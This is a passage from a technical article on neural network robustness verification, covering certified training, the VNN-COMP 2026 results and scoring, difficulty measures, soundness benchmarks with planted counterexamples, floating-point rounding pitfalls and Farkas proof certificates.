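The teachers' results show how much training matters for verification. At 2/255, the teacher classified 88.7% of the test images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4%, but α,β-CROWN proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. For the AD-CERT network, the verifier proved 65.1% of the images robust. The two networks have the same architecture, so depth, width and input dimension cannot explain the difference. Neuron stability probably explains part of it, but interval training also tightens the bounds on unstable neurons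 and changes the margins.

The weight on the interval loss controls the trade-off with accuracy. When Melis and colleagues reduced it on TinyImageNet, a set of more varied photographs, test accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the weight became too small.

The CIFAR-10 figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned on separate validation images, and the results were always worse. They also searched for each method's best combinations of test and certified accuracy, and found that many earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned settings. With better tuning, SABR gained more than one percentage point on both measures at 2/255. They conclude that progress has stalled at 8/255, since plain interval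 training is still among the best methods for some trade-offs.

### Making stable neurons unstable

All these methods change what the network computes. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, avoid this with ReluSplitter, a program that adds unstable neurons without changing the network's output for any input.

Take a stable active neuron with pre-activation z between L and U, and choose a number τ between these limits. ReluSplitter replaces the neuron with two neurons in the same layer and one in a new layer after it:

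a = ReLU(z − τ), b = ReLU(τ − z) and h = ReLU(a − b + τ).

If z is above τ, a is z − τ and b is 0. If z is below τ, a is 0 and b is τ − z. In both cases a − b + τ equals z, so h is the original output. Both a and b are unstable, because z can lie on either side of τ. The program can also multiply the inputs of a and b by constants and divide their outputs by the same constants. Neurons it does not split pass through the new layer unchanged.

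Extra unstable neurons do not always make a problem harder. In the three-neuron example, neuron 3 has z = x₁ − x₂ + 3, which lies between 1 and 5. With τ = 3, the new neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The number of unstable neurons rises from two to four, and the number of nominal patterns rises from 4 to 16. Six patterns occur instead of three, although the network still computes the same three linear functions. The triangle linear program still gives a first bound of −0.1, because the triangles for the new neurons are exact at (−1, 1).

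The new network is also larger, which alone could slow verifiers down. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control for each problem that splits the same neurons into the same number of parts without adding instability. They started from problems that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, and allowed three times as long for the modified versions. The table shows how much longer the unstable version took than the control, as a multiple of the original running time.

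| Benchmark | Verifier | Mean | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.72 | 0.09 | 5.6 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 0.31 | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.59 | 0.32 | 55 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 11.5 | 0.02 | 149 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 5.3 | 0.25 | 65 |
| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 5.9 | 3.0 | 53 |
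| MNIST, fully connected | Marabou | 5.8 | 0.73 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 1.9 | 0.79 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | NeuralSAT | 8.7 | 1.5 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | α,β-CROWN | 3.2 | 0.00 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | NeuralSAT | 3.9 | 0.68 | 78 |

Most medians are low because many of the original problems were trivial, and fixed tasks such as loading the network took up most of the time. The slowdowns were larger on harder problems, where verifiers often hit the time limit before finishing. Of the 41 fully connected MNIST problems, Marabou timed out on 13, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one and NeuralSAT on none. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 timeouts on the CIFAR-10 networks with a 20-minute limit, the verifiers solved only seven.

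The network's function stays the same, so its margins and true robustness do too. These results are therefore the clearest evidence that unstable neurons by themselves can slow verification. However, the controls were imperfect. On the residual networks, α,β-CROWN took about four times as long on average for the controls as for the originals, and it timed out on some controls even though it quickly solved both the original and the unstable version.

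The added neurons come in pairs in which one is active exactly when the other is inactive, so a verifier that uses this dependency needs only one split for both. Unstable neurons in trained networks rarely come in such exact pairs, and each may affect the margin differently, so they may not slow verification by the same amount.

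## What competitions show about scale

ReluSplitter's modified networks are now a benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition that began in 2020. The competition's results cover networks of very different sizes, but they cannot isolate causes as well as ReluSplitter's controlled tests.

### How the competition works

Researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of related instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances.

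The organisers run all the tools on Amazon's cloud. Each team chooses one of three machine types. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits for its instances, which normally total at most six hours. For the 186 ACAS Xu instances, that leaves 116 seconds each.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. Speed within the time limit does not count. The organisers scale the points so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up the results. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. On a traffic sign benchmark with 45 instances, α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples than the runner-up, Vibecheck, which put it 38.9 points ahead. On the largest benchmark, SafeNLP, 14 extra answers would have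 been worth 1.3 points.

### The results of 2026

The table shows the first four tools in the regular track and SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, which came ninth of 13.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
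| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of all instances and also won the extended track, again ahead of Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines known methods, such as zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programs, with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU that its developers call "maybe new". An AI agent can evidently now write a verifier that solves 98% as many instances as the winner. Bak had already developed nnenum, however, so people without his experience might not get the same result.

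SuperSimple solved about half as many instances as α,β-CROWN, but it ran without a GPU and, by Ladner and colleagues' count, took part in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. More than half of the instances it solved, 823, came from SafeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

α,β-CROWN solved 2,694 instances on the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one. On these benchmarks, SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs. The more elaborate verifiers therefore add mostly proofs, as expected if a gradient attack finds most counterexamples.

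### Comparing one year with another

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. NeuralSAT came second, PyRAT third and CORA fourth among seven ranked tools. NeuralSAT's drop to fourth place in 2026 says little about how well it copes with large networks. Penalties for incorrect results left it without points on two benchmarks, and without them it would have finished ahead of PyRAT. PyRAT had also moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

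Total scores are not comparable between years. The highest possible total is 100 points per benchmark, so it rose from 1,200 in 2024, when the regular track had 12 benchmarks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*), to 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. Each score is also relative to the best tool of that year, so a verifier can improve and still score lower. The scoring rules have changed as well. Under the rules in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, the fastest tool on an instance earned two extra points and a wrong answer lost only 100. Rankings can also mislead because the entrants change. Marabou, for example, came third in 2024 but did not compete in the next two years.

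The share of solved instances is a better measure of progress if the networks, properties, time limits and hardware stay the same. These can change even when a benchmark keeps its name. For example, the CIFAR-100 benchmark started in 2022 with four networks and now has only two of them.

ACAS Xu allows the longest comparison because its networks have not changed since 2017. That year, Reluplex took hours on some proofs and timed out on others. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. Depth, width and input dimension stayed the same, so the improvement comes from better methods and faster hardware. The organisers hope to add benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

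### The effect of width

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed a benchmark for 2026, Challenging Certified Training. He used MTL-IBP to train an ordinary and a wider version of the convolutional network CNN-7 for each of three settings. He then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The last column of the table is the test accuracy minus both the certified accuracy and the percentage of timeouts. It gives the share of images that the network classified correctly but not robustly, assuming that no misclassified images timed out, since those need no search.

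| Setting | Network | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Shown not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
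| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts as the ordinary network, and its certified accuracy was almost six percentage points lower. The verifier found about the same share of counterexamples for both, so the lower certified accuracy comes from the timeouts. The wider network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the ordinary network's between 66.0% and 72.6%, so the wider network may still be the more robust of the two.

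Width can cause timeouts in two ways. A wider layer adds more error terms to each bound and can have more unstable neurons, so the search may need more splits. Each bound also takes longer to compute, so the verifier gets through fewer subproblems in 1,000 seconds. The timeout rates do not show how much each effect contributes.

At 8/255, the extra width made almost no difference. Among images that were either certified or timed out, the timeout rate was 3.6% for the ordinary network and 3.7% for the wide one, compared with 9.1% and 19.2% at 2/255. These rates leave out images that the networks misclassified or for which the verifier found counterexamples. There were more of both at 8/255, but having fewer images left to prove robust does not explain the result.

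Training is a more likely explanation. Robustness at a larger radius generally requires more weight on the interval loss, which tightens the bounds and leaves fewer neurons unstable. The verifier can then verify most of the robust images with little or no splitting, even if the layers are wider. The low test accuracy at 8/255 fits this explanation, but Kaulen's data do not include the number of unstable neurons.

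Each combination of setting and width has only one network, and retraining might change the rates. Two widths per setting are also too few to show whether timeouts grow in proportion to width or faster.

### The effect of depth

Competition results are less informative about depth. VNN-COMP has used three MNIST networks with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons, but its scores combine all the networks in a benchmark. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) includes the same three networks in a study of 79 image classifiers, but it also gives totals for whole groups of networks. Neither set of totals isolates the effect of depth. Even with separate results for each network, the six-layer network could be harder to verify simply because it has three times as many hidden neurons as the two-layer one (1,536 versus 512).

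GDVB, a benchmark generator that Dong Xu and co-authors introduced in 2020, offers a way around this problem. It starts from one network and one property, then trains variants in which the numbers of layers and neurons, along with other factors, change in planned combinations. Researchers can then compare deeper and shallower networks with similar numbers of neurons. Retraining still changes the weights and margins, so researchers need several networks of each shape to separate the effect of depth from chance.

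For now, the experiment by Shmuel and Katz is more informative about depth than the competition totals. Increasing network depth from five layers to eight made verification much harder for standard Marabou, but barely harder with partial multi-neuron relaxation.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The number of parameters, meaning weights and biases, is the usual measure of a network's size. It predicts the competition results poorly:

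| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a flight controller) | 275 | 6 | 100% | 10% |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 35% |
| Traffic signs (weights of 1 or −1) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 80% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 (residual networks) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 59.5% |
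| cGAN (image generators) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 83% |

VGG-16 is the largest of these networks, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. PyRAT proved 15 of them, but solved only 8 of the 80 instances for a network with 275 parameters. For the traffic sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any image robust.

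The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Changing a single pixel affects few neurons in the early layers. The first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the image, so one pixel influences at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The rest have fixed values, so they are stable. In the second layer, at most 25 × 64 = 1,600 neurons can change. The verifier still has to compute with all 138 million parameters, but only a small fraction of the neurons in the early layers can add cases to the search.

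α,β-CROWN also proved the properties in which every pixel may change, so having few varying inputs is not the only thing that can make a large network verifiable. Small radii or large margins can have the same effect. The image generators in the cGAN benchmark have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which a verifier can split directly.

These percentages also depend on how proposers choose instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can prove robust, so the 80% refers to the harder ones. On that benchmark, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but did not prove any images robust.

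### The distance to large language models

The networks in the ViT benchmark are the closest in architecture to language models, because they are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of the input. To make verification feasible, the α,β-CROWN team used only two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255.

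α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 images robust. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as robust. The proposers had already removed images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is unlikely to reveal mistaken proofs.

A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers. Attention is another obstacle, because it multiplies activations by one another and applies softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. Fixing the state of every ReLU therefore does not make a transformer affine, so the case analysis no longer ends in exact linear programs. A verifier can split the ranges of the other operations into smaller pieces, but some relaxation error remains in each piece.

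In the SafeNLP benchmark, the verifier checks a small sentence classifier, not a language model. The language model Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a vector, and the benchmark uses 30-dimensional vectors as inputs. The verifier checks the classifier on boxes that enclose the vectors of several rewordings of a sentence. A proof covers the classifier's answer within the box, but it does not guarantee that every other rewording falls inside the box, and it does not cover text that a language model generates.

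Exact verification of a large language model's behaviour is therefore far beyond anything in the competition. A small classifier that filters a language model's inputs is a more realistic target.

### Tuning, selection and verifiers that complement each other

Teams can see the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to them, but they must fix the settings before the organisers release the final test instances. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different approach for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning. A tuned tool may perform worse on a user's new network than it did in the competition, and the organisers want to reduce tuning in future years.

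König tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as a user might run them. The networks came from earlier research, and each verifier had up to an hour per image. The table gives the number of ReLU problems that the three GPU verifiers solved at a radius of 0.012, out of 2,500 for each dataset.

| Verifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
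| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of the three | 2,308 | 2,364 |

BaDNB solved the fewest problems on MNIST and the most on CIFAR-10. By contrast, König found that α,β-CROWN solved nearly everything the other GPU tools solved in the 2022 competition. König attributes the difference mainly to the choice of networks, since the competition used 17 networks to test local robustness. Tuning could also explain part of it.

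Many of the failures in König's study came from errors and memory limits, not from the difficulty of the search. Each of the five verifiers that ran without a GPU returned errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems. Most of these errors either had no known cause or occurred because the verifier did not support the network's structure. On MNIST, nnenum often ran out of its 3 gigabytes of memory. With ten times as much memory, it mostly ran out of time instead.

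Challenging Certified Training shows how strongly the selection of instances affects the results. In Kaulen's initial runs, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 60,000 instances. For the competition, he chose 60 of them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken: for each network, two solved within 10 seconds, two solved in 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer, and three that timed out. α,β-CROWN solved only 63% of these 60, although the networks were the same. The selection also puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage against other tools, because it includes 18 instances on which α,β-CROWN had timed out.

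α,β-CROWN still solved the most instances on this benchmark, 38, followed by Vibecheck with 33, NeuralSAT with 20 and PyRAT with 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. No tool solved the other 21 instances.

The times for single instances vary in ways these totals do not show. Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4 seconds for an image that α,β-CROWN did not solve, and α,β-CROWN found one in 17 seconds for another image, where Vibecheck found none. NeuralSAT proved three images robust in about 14 seconds each, while α,β-CROWN took more than a minute each. For two other images, SuperSimple's attack found counterexamples in under 2 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 39 and 56 seconds.

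## Tests with known answers, wrong verdicts and checkable proofs

The competition's organisers usually do not know the right answer to an instance, so they accept a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. Researchers build networks whose robustness they already know to test whether verifiers are right and find out what makes them fail. SAT ReLU builds such networks using logic formulas. VeriStress-GT, the framework behind *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, has nine ways of building robust instances, each with settings that make the proof harder step by step.

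### Pairs of neurons that are never both inactive

One of the nine uses the pairs from the first section, with pre-activations γ + w·(x − x₀) and γ − w·(x − x₀). Both neurons are unstable if γ is smaller than ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The network takes the larger output of each pair. The correct class's score is the smallest of these values, and all other classes score 0. The two pre-activations in a pair average γ, so the larger output is at least γ, and the margin is therefore at least γ for every input.

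This example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, in the ball of radius 1 around the origin, with γ = 0.5 and two pairs of neurons with w = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1). All four pre-activations range from −1.5 to 2.5. The pairs contribute r₁ = 0.5 + |x₁ + x₂| and r₂ = 0.5 + |x₁ − x₂|, so the margin is at least 0.5. Interval bounds allow both neurons of a pair to be inactive at once and give a lower bound of −5 on the margin.

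The triangle linear program avoids that error because it requires each output to be at least its pre-activation. The two pre-activations of a pair add up to 1, so one output must be at least 0.5. The program loses precision at the minimum over pairs, which the network computes as r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂). The difference r₁ − r₂ is 0 at the origin, but because it ranges from −2 to 2, the triangle allows its ReLU to output 1, which lowers the bound to −0.5. These instances therefore test how a verifier handles both pairs and minima.

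David Troxell and his co-authors ran five verifiers on 225 instances, with a limit of ten minutes each. The table shows how many instances the verifiers proved robust for six of the nine constructions.

| Construction | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pairs | 13 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 | unsupported |
| Radius just below the exact one | 19 of 31 | 27 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
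| Worst input at a corner of the box | 19 of 22 | 19 of 22 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 22 | unsupported |
| Convolutional channels with paired biases | 36 of 46 | 35 of 46 | 36 of 46 | 34 of 46 | 31 of 46 |
| Constant output on the ball | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | unsupported |
| Layers that shrink every change | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

On the exclusive pairs, PyRAT took 21 seconds on average and α,β-CROWN took 70. The ranking depends on the construction, since NeuralSAT and nnenum did best when the radius was close to the exact one. All tools ran on a server's CPU cores, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. The number of pairs, ε and γ all vary together across the 14 instances with exclusive pairs, so these instances do not show how the time grows with the number of pairs alone.

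The networks with constant output show that extra layers add very little verification time if they add no unstable neurons. The first layers of these networks map every input in the ball to the same point, for instance with t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b), which equals t whenever x lies between a and b. Up to 50 wide layers follow, and their neurons cannot change state because their inputs do not change. The four verifiers that support these networks proved all five robust in 4 to 6 seconds on average.

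### Five measures of difficulty

To explain the timeouts, Troxell and his co-authors computed five numbers for each instance, none of which depends on a particular verifier. For the three-neuron network from the first section, they come out as follows:

- The minimum margin is the smallest margin among sampled inputs. If the samples include (−1, 1), it is 0.4.
- The interval gap is the minimum margin minus the interval bound, divided by the absolute value of the minimum margin. Here it is (0.4 + 0.6)/0.4 = 2.5.
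- The unstable fraction is the share of neurons that interval bounds leave unstable, here two thirds.
- Local complexity is the logarithm of the number of different gradients among the samples, after rounding. The network has three regions but only two different gradients, so the value is log 2, or about 0.7.
- Effective dimension is the average of (|g₁| + … + |g_d|)²/(g₁² + … + g_d²), where g is the gradient of the margin. It is 1 if the margin depends on a single input and d if it depends equally on all of them. Here it is about 2.

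The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small. A plausible reason is that splitting quickly settles an instance whose margin depends on only a few inputs, even if many neurons are unstable. But this pattern is a correlation across instances that differ in many ways. The formula for the effective dimension also has a small constant in the denominator, so the value falls towards 0 when the gradient almost vanishes, as it does in the corner instances. A low value can therefore mean that the margin is nearly flat, not that it depends on few inputs.

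The measures also help with older benchmarks. The last 16 of the 90 instances for fully connected MNIST networks had interval gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, which suggests loose bounds. In oval21, at most two verifiers could prove each of seven instances, all of which had effective dimensions above 1,000.

Troxell and his co-authors also tried the numbers of parameters and layers as measures, but dropped both. Parameter counts did not separate large networks that are easy to verify from small ones that are hard to verify. The researchers judged that depth makes verification harder only through effects that the other measures capture better.

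An experiment with polynomial networks, which raise each neuron's weighted sum to a power instead of applying a ReLU, supports this. With five inputs per setting, α,β-CROWN proved every instance in 6 to 9 seconds on average, both when hidden neurons increased from 50 to 500 and when the input dimension increased from 50 to 300. But it proved only one of five when the distance from the ball to a known point on the class border shrank from 0.005 to 0.0001. The expected answers for these networks are less certain than for the others because they come from a numerical search that found no class border inside the ball.

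### Planted counterexamples and a programming error

Networks that are robust by construction can expose a verifier's false counterexamples, but not its false proofs. To catch false proofs, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *SoundnessBench* to have hidden counterexamples. For each of half the inputs in a dataset, they picked a random point in the ball around the input and a random wrong class. They then trained the network to assign that class to the point and to resist attacks everywhere else.

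These goals conflict. If the wrong class wins by a large margin, an attack can find the point easily, so the loss stops rewarding a lead beyond a set limit. Training also reuses attack results from several recent passes, because otherwise fixing one weak spot tended to bring back earlier ones. Afterwards, the researchers discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find or that had not become a counterexample, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot just answer "not robust" every time.

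The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Such errors can otherwise go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues recount that in the 2023 competition, Marabou reported all the vision transformer instances as robust, and no participant found a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. However, a planted counterexample can expose a bug only when the verifier reports that instance as robust, so a verifier that runs out of time passes the test even if its reasoning is wrong.

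VeriStress-GT exposed another bug when its developers set the radius slightly above the exact one. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins to check. One verifier, which the paper leaves unnamed because of anonymous review, returned only the result for the last margin in a preliminary step that used mixed-integer programming. If the third class could win but the ninth could not, it declared the network robust. The verifier's developers have fixed the bug.

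All 225 instances in the main test are robust, but Marabou also falsely reported violations in five, NeuralSAT in two and nnenum in one. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the tested radius was 99.9% of the exact one. The optimisation solver that computes the exact radius has tolerances too, so the known answers are least reliable for instances with radii closest to it, which went up to 99.99% of the exact value.

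### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most verification theory treats a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation, so a property proved for the function may not hold for the program that runs. For example, suppose an input x lies between 0.6 and 1, class A scores ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, and class B always scores 0.5. In real arithmetic, A's score is x, so A wins by at least 0.1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218, so x + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴ for every x in this range. A's score is then 0, and B wins every time.

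The order of operations also affects the result in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on different hardware or software.

Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that ordinary rounding errors can make a verdict wrong near a class border. They found inputs for which a trained network's output contradicted a complete verifier's robustness proof. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and co-authors designed networks whose real robustness differed radically from the verifier's result, and used the method to hide a backdoor. Very small random changes to the weights stopped this attack but may not stop others.

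A more general remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, x + 2²⁴ then lies between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so A's score lies between 0 and 2 and the verifier correctly fails to prove that A wins. If interval bounds follow the same operations in the same order as the deployed network, they also contain its rounded results. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers described their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic without restriction. In 2026, when PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, they limited this claim to computations on the CPU.

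A verifier can also allow for rounding error by proving a larger margin than exact arithmetic would require. If rounding can change the margin by at most 0.001 anywhere in the ball, a proof that the margin exceeds 0.001 in exact arithmetic also shows that the deployed network is robust there. This requires a reliable limit on the rounding error, which depends on the hardware and the order of operations.

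### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the limits, as long as they stayed within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked, because a network can be robust on the exact ball but not on a slightly larger one. One tool could prove robustness while another returned a counterexample, and both could count as correct.

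In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie within the exact limits. The organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software and checked the scores. If the scores met the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had claimed a proof was wrong. If they missed by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earned full points but did not count against other tools, so contradictory answers could both earn points.

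The organisers counted the following incorrect results in the regular track, including reported violations without a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers do not measure false proofs. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. Agate received 46 penalties on ACAS Xu, where 47 instances have counterexamples, so it probably detected most of the violations but returned the wrong inputs.

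A tool can also receive few penalties without reasoning soundly. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports robustness if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs, including 115 on ACAS Xu without a penalty. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "robust" gains points on average if the organisers mark fewer than one guess in 16 as wrong. They do not penalise a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample. They plan to explore scoring against known answers where these exist.

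### Proofs that a small program can check

A claim of robustness is harder to check than a counterexample, unless the verifier writes a proof. In 2022, Omri Isac and co-authors introduced a version of Marabou that does this. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) sets out a proof format in which all numbers are exact fractions, so the checker never rounds.

For each leaf of the search tree, the verifier lists the linear inequalities that hold there and adds the assumption that the margin is at most 0. It then multiplies each inequality by a nonnegative number and adds the results. If the sum says that 0 is less than or equal to a negative number, the inequalities contradict each other, so the leaf contains no violation. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas certificate. Such a list exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

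In the three-neuron example, splitting neuron 1 gives two leaves, and h₂ is the output of neuron 2:

| Neuron 1 | Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ ≤ −0.6 | margin at most 0 | 10 |
| inactive | −x₁ ≤ 1 | side of the box | 1 |
| inactive | x₂ ≤ 1 | side of the box | 1 |
| active | 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ − h₂ ≤ −0.6 | margin at most 0 | 1 |
| active | h₂ − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0 | upper line of neuron 2 | 1 |
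| active | −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | neuron 1 active | 0.4 |
| active | −x₁ ≤ 1 | side of the box | 0.2 |

The inequalities for the inactive leaf add up to 0 ≤ −4, and those for the active leaf add up to 0 ≤ −0.4. Both are impossible, so the network is robust.

The upper line for neuron 2 is valid only if its pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, and these bounds also need a proof. Gokavarapu proves them with multipliers that combine the constraints into the claimed limit instead of a contradiction. In the active leaf, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, so the pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 1. The same kind of certificate can prove that a neuron is stable. In the inactive leaf, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so neuron 2's pre-activation is at most −1 and the neuron stays inactive.

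The only arithmetic the checker needs is multiplying, adding and comparing fractions. It must also confirm that the inequalities match the network and that the leaves cover both states of every split neuron. The verifier itself can keep using fast floating-point code, because the checker rejects any proof that an error has made invalid. Small rounding errors in the multipliers are often repairable. If the sum leaves 0.000001x₁ on the left, adding 0.000001 times the inequality −x₁ ≤ 1 removes it and raises the right-hand side by only 0.000001.

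Requiring such a proof would have exposed the error with the nine margins, because no valid proof can rule out a class that can win. It would not have helped with the rounding example, where the proof is correct for real-number arithmetic but the deployed network behaves differently.

### How large the proofs become

Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction in a system of linear inequalities with d variables can be shown using at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many inequalities there are. The system for ACAS Xu has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and two variables for each of the 300 neurons, so d is 610 and each leaf requires at most 611 multipliers. If a leaf fixes every neuron, the checker can express everything in terms of the five inputs and six multipliers are enough, but it has to work out the affine functions itself.

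The number of leaves matters more. A tree with 37,000 splits, the average for one of Reluplex's ACAS Xu properties, has 37,001 leaves, so its certificates could contain up to 23 million multipliers, not counting those for the neurons' limits. Many processors can easily share the work of checking the leaves, but the total work still grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

A method that shortens the search can therefore also shorten the proof, if the checker can verify its steps. For the 124-neuron network in the section on worst-case proofs, a certificate that follows the search tree would cover more than 2 billion leaves. Checking the short mathematical argument instead would require rules for combining cases, such as those behind cutting planes, and each added rule makes the checker larger and harder to trust.

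Ladner and colleagues eventually want the competition to require proofs of robustness. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof-producing methods are currently tied to particular verifiers. Planted counterexamples therefore remain the more practical test for other verifiers.
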